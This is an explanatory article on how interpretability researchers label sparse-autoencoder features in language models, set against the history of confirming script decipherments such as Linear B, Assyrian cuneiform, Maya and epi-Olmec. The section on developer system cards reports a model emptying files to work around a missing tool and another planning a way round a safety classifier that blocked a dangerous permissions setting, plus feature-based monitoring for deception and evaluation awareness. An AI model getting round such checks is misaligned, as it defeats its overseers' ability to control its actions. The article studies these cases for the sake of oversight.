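# What would count as a confirmed decipherment of a neural network's internal features

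## What is a feature label, and why does it need confirming?

A feature label is a short description, such as "mathematical terms" or "misspelled words", of what one internal component of a neural network represents. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, attach labels to thousands of components in a single language model. At least one large AI developer now relies on these labels when it assesses how its models behave.

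Researchers label features because nobody writes the rules that a language model follows. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical parameters, a little at a time, to make the model better at its tasks. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly, because each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but do not know why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see.

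### Neurons and superposition

A language model takes in text as small pieces, mostly words and parts of words, and passes each piece through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for that piece, called an activation. In the simplest case, each number is the output of one neuron. One way to find out what the network represents is to note what makes each neuron's output go up. This works for some neurons, but many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in a well-known vision model responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

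The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each one over many neurons, with overlap between them. Each meaning then corresponds to a direction, a fixed proportion among the entries of the activation (for example, two up on the first neuron for every one down on the second). A feature is any neuron or direction in the network that somebody proposes as the carrier of one meaning.

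Two neurons can represent three features if each feature is an arrow of length one drawn from the centre of a sheet of paper, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The two neurons are the horizontal and vertical coordinates. When only the first feature is present, the activation lies along the first arrow and measures minus one half along each of the others, so discarding negative readings leaves the right answer. When all three features are present together, they cancel out and the activation is zero, so the arrangement works only if few features occur at once. The horizontal neuron reads one half for both the feature at 60 degrees and the feature at 300 degrees, although the two may be unrelated. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this kind of overlap comes with encoding more features than a model has dimensions, so that activating one feature also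 activates others to a lesser extent.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions shared among many neurons, researchers have to find the directions before they can name them. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used one in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design used in current language models. Later teams applied the method to much larger models.

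Training an SAE means making one quantity as small as possible. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give its common form:

L = E[ ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λ Ω(z) ]

h is the activation. The SAE's first half, the encoder, turns h into z, a much longer list with one entry per feature, and typically sets any negative entry to zero. D is the dictionary, which holds one direction per feature. Dz is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its entry in z, and b is a constant offset. h − b − Dz is the part of h missing from the reconstruction, and ‖ ‖² turns it into a single number, the reconstruction error. Ω(z) is the sparsity penalty, which in a simple version is the sum of the entries of z. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. E is the average over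 all the activations used in training.

A feature fires on an input when its entry in z is above zero. Typically fewer than 1 per cent of the features fire on any one input.

The choice of λ can change which features count as present in an activation. Suppose an SAE could rewrite the same activation in two ways: with two features whose entries add up to 4, leaving an error of 0.5, or with five features whose entries add up to 6, leaving an error of 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the losses are 0.9 and 0.7, so the five-feature version has the lower loss. With λ at 0.5, they are 2.5 and 3.1, so the two-feature version does.

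The formula has terms for accuracy and economy but none for meaning. Researchers hope that the directions that serve both goals will also be ones a person could name. They often seem to be, but training does not guarantee it. Researchers also haven't settled whether SAE features are the right units to name. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons in a model's MLP layers give as sparse a description as SAEs do.

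### How a feature gets its label

What comes out of training is a set of numbered directions. Take an invented one, feature 4,112 in an SAE with 16,384 features. To label it, a researcher first runs the language model and the SAE over a large body of text, records how strongly feature 4,112 fires at each point, and sorts the results. The top of the list might look like this:

| Passage | Strength of firing |
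| --- | --- |
| The flight to Oslo was cancelled because of fog | 9.1 |
| Organisers have called off Saturday's match | 8.8 |
| The council postponed its vote until March | 8.6 |
| They told the caterers that the wedding was off | 8.3 |
| Tonight's performance will not go ahead | 8.1 |

The researcher then shows these passages to an explainer, now usually another language model but sometimes a person, and asks what they have in common. The explainer answers "cancelled or postponed events". The researcher stores this label with the feature's number, perhaps on a public site such as Neuronpedia, where each feature has a page showing its label and activating passages. Anyone who later sees feature 4,112 fire will read that the model is representing a cancelled or postponed event.

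*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026), a study of training data for language models, followed the same steps with an SAE that had only 32 features. For each feature, the researchers retrieved the 15 model-written responses that activated it most, asked GPT-5 what characteristics or stylistic patterns the responses shared, and used its answer as the label.

Language models do this work because there are too many features for people to handle. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for diagnosing faulty labels, reports that SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features. At five minutes a feature, one person working forty hours a week would need about eight months for the smaller number and more than ten years for the larger. Studies that include human inspection have therefore often stopped at around a hundred features.

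### Why the label is only a hypothesis

The table above omits nearly everything that feature 4,112 does. Suppose the feature also fires, at strengths between 1 and 4, on thousands of passages such as "The concert starts at eight" and "Polling stations open on Thursday". Then it tracks scheduled events in general and fires most strongly on cancellations. Or suppose it also fires on news of failed exams and lost luggage. Then "disappointments" would be a more accurate label. The five passages in the table fit "cancellations", "scheduled events" and "disappointments" equally well. They also don't show whether the feature stays silent on "The clerk cancelled the stamp". That sentence is a hard negative for the "cancellations" label, meaning an input that resembles the cases the label describes but on which the feature should not fire. An explainer given only the top of the list could not choose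 among the three labels, because the sorting had removed the passages that would distinguish them.

Asking the explainer for the common pattern presupposes that there is one, and a fluent reader can nearly always supply it. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which plainly has to do with typing errors. An explainer that ignored the spelling would find friends, addresses and things received, and could reasonably answer "correspondence". Kim and colleagues sort labels by standard failures, which include missing a surface pattern, as here, and missing a shared context, such as the topic or tone of the passages. They also have a separate category for features that fire on a jumble of examples with no coherent pattern, where the best answer would be that no label fits.

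Researchers can't correct these mistakes by looking up what feature 4,112 was for, because nobody designed it. They do score labels, usually by testing whether another language model can use the label to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Kim and colleagues point out that this makes the process self-referential, because language models both write the explanations and judge them.

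A label can also be read in two ways. "Cancelled or postponed events" might mean that text about cancellations makes the feature fire, or that the feature, when it fires, pushes the model towards writing about cancellations. Lamsiyah and colleagues call the first kind of description input-oriented and the second output-oriented, and a list of top passages is evidence only for the first. They treat any feature description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour, and they rank a label as weak if only selected activating examples support it. They rank it higher if it predicts where the feature will and won't fire on unseen text, and higher still if it also holds up on hard negatives and distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

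### What rests on labels

A weak label may do little harm in exploratory research, where researchers use it to decide where to look next. Its accuracy matters more when a developer uses it to judge a model.

In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the developer's report on testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It listed concepts including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and used contrasting pairs of examples to find features that corresponded to them. It added other features that had caught its researchers' attention. During the later stages of training, it sampled transcripts of the model at work and flagged those on which one of these features fired strongly enough to rank in the top 1 per cent relative to a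 comparison set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups.

One flagged episode came from a coding task that involved deleting files. Because of a bug, the model had no tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this plan, a feature labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired. Anthropic worried that training on such an episode could get the model used to working around unstated limits, even when it "internally represents" doing so as a moral wrong, and that the habit might spread. The moral part of this reading comes from the label. Without the label, the episode shows only that the model lacked a tool and found a workaround that produced a valid solution. If the feature actually tracks something milder, such as awkward admissions that a job was not done as asked, there is much less reason to worry.

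Anthropic's pipeline discarded groups of transcripts in which a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. This step was sensible, because a label like "deception" does not show whether the model is deceiving someone or only reading or writing about deception.

In another episode from the same system card, a safety classifier, a program that screens the model's actions, stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model planned a way round the block, and features related to policy violations and secrecy fired as it did so, although the text didn't mention concealment. Anthropic also used a version of the model trained to put individual activations into words, which described the workaround as a legitimate part of the task, though the company warns that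 this tool can invent details. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model's circumvention of a check and did not show that it thought circumvention was wrong. The label "policy violation" therefore described the model's action correctly but could have misled a reader into thinking the model knew it was doing wrong, and the feature's firing alone could not settle whether it did.

Developers have since added methods that do not use the fixed list of features. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a check on model internals that uses a network to write a new description of each activation it receives. For the next version, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, such internal readings connected an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect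 of evaluation awareness*, the forum contributor cheema (2026) finds this figure hard to interpret. Conclusions about behaviour still depend on whether the verbal description of an activation is right.

### The same problem in unknown scripts

Someone deciphering an unknown script starts in a similar position. The signs recur in various contexts, but nobody alive knows what they stood for. The decipherer studies the inscriptions, proposes a value for each sign (a sound or a word), and checks whether the texts make sense with those values.

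Whether a reading makes sense is a poor test on its own. A decipherer who can choose which inscriptions to present, and change a sign's value whenever a line comes out badly, can produce a readable text from almost anything, and many people have sincerely done so. Since Jean-François Champollion's work on Egyptian hieroglyphs in the 1820s, scholars have accepted some proposed readings and rejected many more, including some that had looked persuasive on the examples their proposers chose. They now have fairly definite ideas about what a reading must do before anyone should believe it. A feature label is also a proposed reading, usually written by a machine in a few seconds from a handful of passages, and very few labels have had to meet similar demands.

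## How were the accepted decipherments of ancient scripts confirmed?

Linear B is a good decipherment to begin with because Michael Ventris, the English architect who deciphered it, circulated his working notes, mistakes included, before he knew the answer. Palace scribes in Crete and mainland Greece used the script on clay tablets in the late Bronze Age, and nobody had found a text that repeated any of it in a known script. In 1952 Ventris announced that the tablets were written in an early form of Greek. John Chadwick, a specialist in Greek dialects, joined him a few weeks later. *The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) describes the work and answers its critics, though Chadwick was himself a party to the dispute.

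### A grid without sounds

Scholars understood a good deal about Linear B before anyone could pronounce a sign. The scribes used about 89 signs in groups, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a script with one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. After many of the words, the scribes drew a picture of the goods and wrote a number. A word that often appeared before a picture of a sword was probably a word for a sword, and a word before the sum at the end of a list meant "total". Chadwick points out that these meanings could later be used to check the decipherment, because they did not depend on the sound of any sign.

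The American classicist Alice Kober showed in the 1940s that words in Linear B changed their endings, as words do in Latin. The University of Cambridge illustrates why this helps with the Italian word for "good", which is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. A syllabic script would spell these bu-o-no and bu-o-na, so their last signs would differ but share the consonant n. Someone who knows no Italian but sees one sign replace the other at the end of a word can still infer that the two signs probably share a consonant.

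Ventris collected many more links of this kind, as well as links between signs that shared a vowel. If a set of masculine nouns all take the same ending, as *dominus* and *servus* do in Latin, their last syllables have different consonants and the same vowel. Spelling mistakes helped too, since a scribe who wrote one sign and then corrected it to another had probably confused two similar sounds. By September 1951 Ventris had arranged the signs in a grid, with five columns for vowels and fifteen rows for consonants. He did not yet know which vowels and consonants they were.

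Scholars refer to the signs by number. Three rows of the grid as it stood in February 1952, with two of the columns left out, look like this:

| | Vowel 1 | Vowel 2 | Vowel 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consonant 6 | 37 | 05 | 66 |
| Consonant 7 | 41 | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant 8 | 30 | 52 | 06 |

In June 1952 Ventris tested the idea that a group of words, including some Kober had studied, were names of Cretan towns. He took three sound values from outside the grid. Sign 08 began so many words that it was probably the plain vowel a. Signs 06 and 37 looked like the signs for na and ti in the Cypriot syllabary, a later script scholars could already read. Signs in the same row of the grid shared a consonant, and signs in the same column shared a vowel. If 06 was na and 37 was ti, then sign 30, which was in the row of 06 and the column of 37, had to be ni.

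Homer mentions Amnisos, a harbour near Knossos. A script that can write only a consonant followed by a vowel would have to spell the name roughly *a-mi-ni-so*, so Ventris looked for a word with sign 08 first and sign 30 third. The tablets contained one suitable word, 08-73-30-12. Sign 73 was already in the *i* column, as the spelling required. Sign 12 then had to be *so*, which made consonant 7 an *s* and vowel 2 an *o*.

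After that, several readings followed without any new guess. Sign 52 became no, 05 became to and 31 became sa. Another common name, 70-52-12, now ended in -no-so, and sign 70 also belonged to the o column. Reading its consonant as k gave ko-no-so, or Knossos. The two words for "total", 05-12 and 05-31, became to-so and to-sa, which are forms of the Greek for "so much". Kober had already shown that scribes used one of these words for men and the other for women, and the Greek forms have the same difference in gender.

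The grid mattered because it left little freedom in choosing sound values. A wrong guess about Amnisos would have put wrong sounds into a whole row and a whole column, turning other words into nonsense. Ventris also wasn't hoping to find Greek. He had spent years trying to connect the language with Etruscan, called the June note "a frivolous digression", and warned his readers that the Greek idea would probably end in absurdities. He made some mistakes, such as reading sign 61 as i instead of o, but each value was used in enough words for the errors to show up.

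Chadwick copied the grid from a colleague of Ventris's that summer and tried it himself. In four days he had found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not noticed. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence*, Chadwick's first letter also proposed the value pu for a sign that Ventris had not read, which made the name of Pylos legible. The two men had arrived separately at some of the same values. Chadwick thought this could only mean that the values were right or that Ventris had planted them, but a shared mistake could also have led them to agree, since both were working from the same grid and looking for the same language.

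### The tripod and horse tablets

Better evidence came from a tablet that neither man had used. Carl Blegen, the American archaeologist in charge of the excavation at Pylos, dug up new tablets in 1952, and his team cleaned them over the winter. By then Ventris and Chadwick had finished an article with proposed values for 65 signs. In May 1953 Blegen wrote to Ventris that he had tried the values on one of the new tablets, an inventory of vessels with a drawing beside each entry. These are some of the entries:

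| Drawing and number | Word, by Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cauldron on three legs, 2 | ti-ri-po-de | two tripods |
| Cauldron on three legs, 1 | ti-ri-po | tripod |
| Pot with four handles, 1 | qe-to-ro-we | four-eared |
| Pot with three handles, 1 | ti-ri-jo-we | three-eared |
| Pot with no handles, 1 | a-no-we | earless |

"Ear" was the ordinary Greek word for the handle of a pot. The words change exactly where the drawings change. The element ti-ri, "three", appears in the words for vessels with three legs and for those with three handles. All the words for handles end in -o-we. Early Greek had a special form for two of a thing, and the scribe used it for the cauldrons beside the number 2.

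Blegen asked whether coincidence was excluded, and Chadwick called the odds against it astronomical but gave no figure. Four signs drawn at random from the 65 would spell qe-to-ro-we about once in 18 million draws. This somewhat overstates the evidence for the decipherment, because other spellings would also have passed as Greek for "four-eared". But coincidence would still be unlikely after many such allowances, because several entries fit their drawings at once.

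The word for "four" also resolved an earlier objection to Greek. Ventris had worked out from its position at the ends of words that sign 78 meant "and". In June 1952 he could not connect it with the Greek *te*, and he listed this as evidence against the language being Greek. The sign turned out to be qe, which also begins the word for "four". The linguist L. R. Palmer pointed out that few languages have a word for "and" that sounds like the beginning of their word for "four". Latin (*-que* and *quattuor*) and Greek (*te* and *tessares*) are two of them. Linguists had long ago inferred that early Greek had a kw sound in such words and later lost it.

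A few entries on the tablet fitted the decipherment badly. One kind of jar is called qe-to, for which nobody had a certain Greek equivalent. In another entry the scribe used the form for two vessels beside the number 1, which Chadwick thought was a slip. Some opponents later alleged that Ventris had seen the tablet early and based his sound values on it. Blegen answered that its fragments were excavated in the same weeks that Ventris was writing his June note, and that nobody could have read them before they were cleaned.

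Arthur Evans, who excavated Knossos, had a tablet with two lines of horses' heads followed by numbers. In each line one head was smaller and had no mane, and the two signs before it looked like Cypriot po and lo. Evans noticed that they matched *polos*, the Greek for "foal", but he rejected the match because he was convinced that the language could not be Greek. In 1955 Chadwick found the tablet's missing left-hand end in a tray of damaged fragments in the museum at Iraklion. It contained the first word of each line. With Ventris's sound values, these were i-qo, "horses", and o-no, "asses". Critics objected that the asses look just like the horses, and Chadwick suggested that the scribes had no separate sign for an ass. The drawings therefore support the reading "horses" more strongly than "asses".

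Later finds provided more confirmations of this kind. Ernst Risch, a linguist in Zürich, worked out that a rare sign, previously read as two signs, must have the value dwo. A tablet found later at Pylos uses that sign for the word "two", with the figure 2 beside it. A list of women's names, found at Mycenae in the winter of 1957–8, includes a-re-ka-sa-da-ra and te-o-do-ra, Alexandra and Theodora.

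### Could the words that fixed the values also confirm them?

A. J. Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, published the first serious attack on Ventris's decipherment in 1956. He admitted that many phrases made good sense, but he did not know which words Ventris had used to establish the sound values of the signs. Those words would make sense even if the values were wrong.

Chadwick called this a fair objection at first sight and answered it with a made-up cipher. Suppose an English message contains six words whose positions show their parts of speech. The nouns are XYZ and ZYX, the verbs are XY and ZY, and the adjectives are XYYZ and YZZ. If XYZ is GOD, the others come out as DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD. If XYZ is CAT, they come out as TAC, CA, TA, CAAT and ATT. Since the decipherer chose the first word, only the other five count as evidence.

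He then did the same with real words. Suppose that Ventris had fixed the values from the phrase to-sa pa-ka-na, "so many swords", which appears beside a picture of a sword. With those values, the same signs also spell ka-sa-to, the name Xanthos, and pa-sa, "all", as well as most of the name of the Cretan town Phaistos. The grid provides a second check because Ventris had put sa, pa, ka and na in one column, as signs with the same vowel, before he knew which vowel it was.

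The cipher slightly overstates the case. English spelling, as in GOOD, records nearly every consonant, whereas the scribes of Linear B left many out. Under the proposed rules, the sign ka could stand for ka, ga or kha, with or without various consonants after it, and critics counted as many as seventy possible syllables. Looser rules make it easier to find a Greek word for any string of signs. Emmett Bennett, the leading expert on the Pylos tablets, told Ventris in 1952 that he disliked this freedom, and Douglas Young later compared the rules to a parlour game. Palaima (2020), in *Cryptanalysis, Decipherment and the Phaistos Disc*, attributes Young's objection to his never having mastered the subject. Chadwick replied that a word's context rules out most of the theoretical readings.

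The tripod tablet is a better answer to Beattie than the cipher, since nobody had used its words to work out the decipherment, and it finally convinced Bennett. Beattie never accepted the decipherment. He and Ernst Grumach, a critic in Berlin, questioned Ventris and Chadwick's interpretation of the drawings. Chadwick conceded that the helmet might be something else and that the body armour was unclear, but he did not accept that anyone could mistake the number of legs on a tripod.

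### What remained unread

Ventris and Chadwick's decipherment was incomplete and partly wrong. They had marked seven of their first 65 values as tentative, and one value was completely mistaken. A few rare signs still had no value years later. S. Levin, a later critic, tested each sign under a very strict rule. About half passed, and Chadwick said the others failed only because the tablets lacked the kind of evidence Levin demanded.

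Names were the largest group of words whose readings were hard to confirm. Chadwick estimated that at least 65 per cent of the complete words with a usable context are proper names, and probably nearer 75 per cent. Their place in the lists shows that they are names, but the drawings don't show which names they are. A decipherer can often think of two or three Greek names that would fit the signs and has no way to choose among them.

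Even a complete translation can leave a text's meaning unclear. One tablet from Pylos records fourteen women who were slaves of the priestess "on account of sacred gold". Every word is legible, but nobody knows what the sacred gold was or why the scribe noted it.

### Four sealed translations

A century earlier, the decipherers of Assyrian cuneiform had faced a more basic doubt. Edward Hincks, an Irish clergyman, and Henry Rawlinson, a British officer and diplomat, had worked out values for many of the signs, and they held that a single sign could have several different sounds. *El desciframiento de la escritura cuneiforme* (Torres Torres, 2007) describes sceptics who replied that the Assyrians themselves could never have read such a script, so the system had to be false. Producing a translation could not settle the matter, because a rival could produce one too. Where Rawlinson found the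 names of Darius and Xerxes and accounts of great wars, a Mr Forster found small incidents in the lives of an architect and his workmen, according to a document published by the Talbot Project, which edits the papers of William Henry Fox Talbot.

Talbot, a pioneer of photography who also studied cuneiform, proposed a test. In March 1857 he sent the Royal Asiatic Society in London a sealed translation of an inscription that Rawlinson was about to publish. He explained that a matching translation made independently before Rawlinson's was published would be stronger evidence than later agreement, which doubters would attribute to Rawlinson's authority. The society then asked Rawlinson, Hincks and the German-born scholar Julius Oppert for sealed translations of the same text.

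The text came from a clay prism of the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser I. Oracc's *Tiglath-pileser I 01*, a modern online edition, dates it to about 1114–1076 BC. The text moves from wars to hunting to temple building and is full of names, so a translator could not easily guess what came next. Three examiners, the Dean of St Paul's, the historian George Grote and the Egyptologist Gardner Wilkinson, opened the packets and compared the translations passage by passage. H. H. Wilson, a Sanskrit scholar who could not attend, made his own comparison, paragraph by paragraph. The examiners had to judge only how far the translations agreed, and the Dean and Grote expressly declined to judge how the decipherers had reached their sign values. The society published all four versions with the examiners' reports as *Inscription of Tiglath Pileser I* (1857).

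Rawlinson and Talbot covered the whole text, although Talbot left out passages that he found obscure. Hincks had time for 28 of the 54 paragraphs. Oppert translated 21, in English, which was not his language, and from a poorer copy of his own. All four took the text to be a record of the king's campaigns and buildings, and Wilson found that the main purport of nearly every paragraph agreed. One paragraph lists 39 countries. Hincks did not translate it, and the other three gave almost all the names in the same form. The disagreements were of several kinds:

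| Passage | Rawlinson | Talbot | Hincks | Oppert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A conquered country | Comukha | Kumikhi | Qummukh | Dummukh |
| The god paired with Anu | Vul | Yem | Iv | Ao |
| Animals the king hunted | wild buffaloes | *amsi*, left untranslated | wild elephants | not translated |
| Paragraph 32 | the king's hunting trips | capture of a city that had not paid tribute | pursuit of foreigners who had not paid tribute | not translated |

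The examiners noticed that where the versions differed widely, the translators had often already marked the passage as doubtful. Rawlinson, for example, had noted that paragraph 32 was very difficult. He expressed doubt about passages where the versions did differ, which is some evidence that he knew what he could and could not read.

The four translators were only partly independent. They worked in different places and did not discuss the text, and Oppert used a different copy. But all of them had adopted sign values that Rawlinson and Hincks had proposed earlier, and Wilson said this accounted for at least part of the agreement on names. People who apply the same table of values to the same signs will get the same sounds, even if the values are wrong. The agreement on the list of 39 countries therefore shows mainly that three of the men could apply the table consistently. The table did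 not settle how to read the god's name, and the four men produced four different names, none of which was the correct one, Adad.

A shared table of sound values explains the agreement in meaning less well. The translators had to turn strings of sounds into sentences by comparing them with Hebrew and related languages. If the values had been badly wrong, the sounds would seldom have formed sentences at all, and four people forcing meanings onto them, as Forster did, would probably have produced different translations. The four shared some expectations about what an Assyrian king would boast of, which could explain part of the general resemblance. Their agreement on numbers impressed the examiners but is weaker evidence, because the scribes wrote numbers as numerals instead of spelling out their sounds.

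Wilkinson judged that the four versions were as alike as four independent translations of an ordinary Egyptian inscription would be. Wilson thought that the test had established the values of the signs "almost definitively", but that the meanings of many words were still to be settled.

### Turkey, dog and eleven

The decipherment of the Maya script of Central America includes an example of cross-checking small enough to follow in full. In his main paper on the script, published in 1952, Yuri Knorozov, a Soviet scholar trained in Egyptology, argued that many Maya signs stood for syllables. He started from a list of signs and sounds that Diego de Landa, a Spanish bishop, had recorded in Yucatán in the sixteenth century.

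In one of the surviving Maya books, two signs accompany a picture of a turkey. The first resembles a sign that Landa had recorded for the sound ku. The word for turkey in Yucatec, a Maya language still spoken today, is *kutz*. Knorozov supposed that the scribe had written ku-tzu and that readers dropped the last vowel, so the second sign would be tzu. Two signs also accompany a picture of a dog, the first of which is the same tzu sign. An old Yucatec word for dog is *tzul*, which makes the second sign lu. In a third passage, the sequence of numbers requires an eleven, and the scribe had written three signs instead of the usual bars and dots. The first sign is damaged, but the other two are lu and ku, which fit *buluk*, the Yucatec word for eleven.

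| Where the word stands | Signs | Yucatec word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By a picture of a turkey | ku-tzu | *kutz* |
| By a picture of a dog | tzu-lu | *tzul* |
| Where the number eleven belongs | (damaged)-lu-ku | *buluk* |

Each legible sign occurs in two of the words. The words for turkey and dog together give values for tzu and lu, so both legible signs in the word for eleven already have values. The reader cannot change either value without misreading another word.

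J. Eric S. Thompson, the most influential Maya scholar of the period, rejected Knorozov's approach. He regarded the script as largely symbolic and explained the dog glyph through the dog's place in Maya beliefs about death. The association may have been real, and the explanation was plausible, but it gave no sound value to either part of the glyph. The explanation therefore couldn't help anyone read the glyphs for "turkey", "eleven" or anything else, and no other text could have shown that it was wrong.

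Three short words would not be enough to confirm the decipherment of a whole script. In *Theory and Method in Maya Decipherment*, Zender (2017) sets three criteria for a proposed Maya reading. It should fit contexts numerous and varied enough to test it, follow the script's known grammar and spelling habits, and be constrained by something outside the script, such as a picture or a parallel text. He adopts a phrase from the Maya scholars Stephen Houston and Simon Martin, who say a strong reading needs "a redundancy of proof".

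### What decipherers ask of a reading

*Silent letters from the past* (Robinson, 2002) quotes Ventris's own requirements for a decipherment, which he set out in three stages. The decipherer first analyses all the available inscriptions exhaustively. He then substitutes experimental sounds for the signs and looks for words and inflections in a known or supposed language. Finally, he makes "a decisive check", preferably on material he has not used, to rule out "fantasy, coincidence or circular reasoning". *Hopes and Failures*, a chapter of Chadwick's book, applies the same rule to guesses. Trial and error may find the right answer, but guessing an answer is no evidence for it, so all of its support has to come from fresh texts.

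The Maya scholar Michael Coe drew up a list of five "pillars" that he thought every successful decipherment had rested on. In Zender's version they are these:

1. Scholars know what type of script it is. A count of the signs usually shows this: fewer than forty suggest an alphabet, forty to a hundred a syllabary, and several hundred a mixture of word signs and sound signs.
2. They have a large and varied body of accurately recorded texts.
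3. They know the language, or can reconstruct it from its relatives.
4. They know something of the culture, above all the names of its places and rulers.
5. They have a bilingual text, a biscript or some comparable constraint, which can be as simple as a set of pictures beside the words.

Zender treats the pillars both as conditions for starting on a script and as measures of how much anyone can learn from it. Etruscan has all of them except a known language, so scholars can read most Etruscan inscriptions aloud but understand little of what they read. Where there are few texts and no biscript, as with the Isthmian script of Mexico, a proposed decipherment can remain in dispute for decades. Zender also thinks that people have made too much of Ventris's success without a bilingual text. Ventris had recognisable drawings and at least six signs that Linear B shares with the Cypriot syllabary,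 which provided part of the information he would have got from a bilingual.

Robinson, in *Lost languages*, proposes a test that applies whatever method the decipherer used. A decipherment should yield consistent readings of new samples of the script, preferably by people other than the decipherer. Blegen met this condition with the tripod tablet. The translators of 1857 met it in part, since the inscription was new to them but two of the four had devised the system they were testing.

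Robinson adds that decipherment is a matter of degree. Any trained Egyptologist would understand nearly every word of a hieroglyphic inscription in much the same way, whereas nobody has read the Indus Valley script to the satisfaction of most specialists. Maya is in between. Most scholars think they can read as much as 85 per cent of the inscriptions, but many individual glyphs remain obscure or disputed.

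Scholars can also accept a decipherment before they have finished correcting it. They began reading Anatolian hieroglyphs without a biscript, and a bilingual text published in the 1940s and 1950s confirmed that they were on the right track. According to Zender, it also led them to revise many of the sign values and their view of which languages the script was related to.

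## Why were other decipherments rejected or left open?

Scholars reject proposed decipherments for several reasons. A reading may fail on a text its author had not seen, or a rival reading may fit the same texts just as well. There may be too little text to test any reading, or the method may be so loose that it could produce a plausible reading of anything. Careful specialists run into these problems as well as amateurs, and specialists sometimes disagree for decades about whether a decipherment has failed.

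### Testing the Isthmian script on new texts

Scribes in southern Mexico used the Isthmian script, also called epi-Olmec, from perhaps 500 BC to AD 500. John Justeson, one of two epigraphers who say they can read it, counted only twelve known texts in *Mesoamerican Writing Systems* (2012). Six of them have a reasonably legible run of signs apart from dates. The longest by far, with about 400 signs, is carved above the figure of a ruler on a basalt slab found at La Mojarra, in Veracruz, in 1986.

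In 1993 Justeson and Terrence Kaufman published *A decipherment of epi-Olmec hieroglyphic writing* in *Science*. With no biscript to work from, they reconstructed an early form of the Zoquean languages, which people still speak in the region, and looked for its vocabulary and grammatical endings in the signs. They also took clues from the calendar and from other scripts, including Maya. By their reading, the La Mojarra text describes a ruler's rise to kingship through years of warfare and ritual.

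Justeson and Kaufman knew that a text cannot confirm a reading derived from it. Down To Earth's *Ancient Mexican script yields up its secrets* reports that they used the inscription on a small stone figure, the Tuxtla Statuette, as an independent control. In the unpublished paper *An independent test of Epi-Olmec decipherment*, Kaufman and Justeson (1994) tested their decipherment on a potsherd and a clay object known as the O'Boyle mask.

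A better opportunity came in November 1995, while museum staff were preparing the La Mojarra slab for display. A geologist noticed that some erosion lines on one side ran the wrong way, and these turned out to be the remains of another column of writing. Justeson and Kaufman (1997), in *A Newly Discovered Column in the Hieroglyphic Text on La Mojarra Stela*, reported examining it at night under artificial light and said they could transcribe and translate nearly all of it. According to Schuster (1997), in *Epi-Olmec Decipherment*, they took it to mean that the ruler had held a certain title for 12 or 13 years and could turn himself into an animal. It also seemed to mention a human sacrifice described on the front. Kaufman said that reading such a long sequence with the existing sign values and spelling rules amounted to a proof.

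Lloyd Anderson, a linguist who had published his own study of the La Mojarra text, disagreed. His mailing list message *Language of the Olmecs* (1999) described the column as almost completely unreadable, because the grain of the stone runs vertically and most of the vertical strokes have disappeared into it. When a sign was doubtful, Justeson and Kaufman assumed that it was one they already knew from the front of the slab. Anderson thought this was reasonable, and for two texts on one monument it probably is. But it makes the test easier to pass, because it replaces unclear signs with signs that already have values.

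Anderson also argued that even a perfectly preserved column would have confirmed less than Kaufman thought. Its phrases resemble phrases on the front, which supports the division of the text into phrases. But several investigators had already found most of those phrases by looking for repeated sequences, which are there whatever language the scribe was writing. To support Zoquean in particular, the column needed a word whose meaning could be checked independently, as the drawings on the tripod tablet had allowed for Linear B.

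Stephen Houston and Michael Coe, both Maya specialists, then tried the values on a longer text, on the back of a stone mask in the style of Teotihuacan, the ancient city near modern Mexico City. Houston had already examined the 1993 argument and found it flimsy. He said that the values "didn't work at all" in the new text (Rice 2004, *BYU archaeologist helps disprove scholars' deciphering claims*) and that the result was "a nonsensical pattern" (BYU News, *Mesoamerican relic provides new clues to mysterious ancient writing system*).

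This is evidence against the decipherment, but two things weaken it somewhat. The mask is probably at least 150 years later than the slab, so both the language and the script could have changed. Mesoweb (2004) also reports that 25 of the mask's roughly 101 glyphs were new to the script, so at least a quarter of the text had no proposed values. A correct but incomplete decipherment would also produce a broken text there, but it shouldn't produce nonsense in the stretches where every sign has a value.

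Justeson still held to the Zoquean reading in 2012. He mentioned the mask only to say that it gives no evidence about certain archaic features of the language, which doesn't answer the charge that his values turn the mask's text into nonsense. Zender reports that Kaufman and Justeson have also appealed to a consensus among the people who know the evidence best, but he doesn't think this answers the objection that their method was too weakly constrained. He does point out that at least eight of their signs have the same form as Maya signs with similar values, which gives their reading some support from outside the texts.

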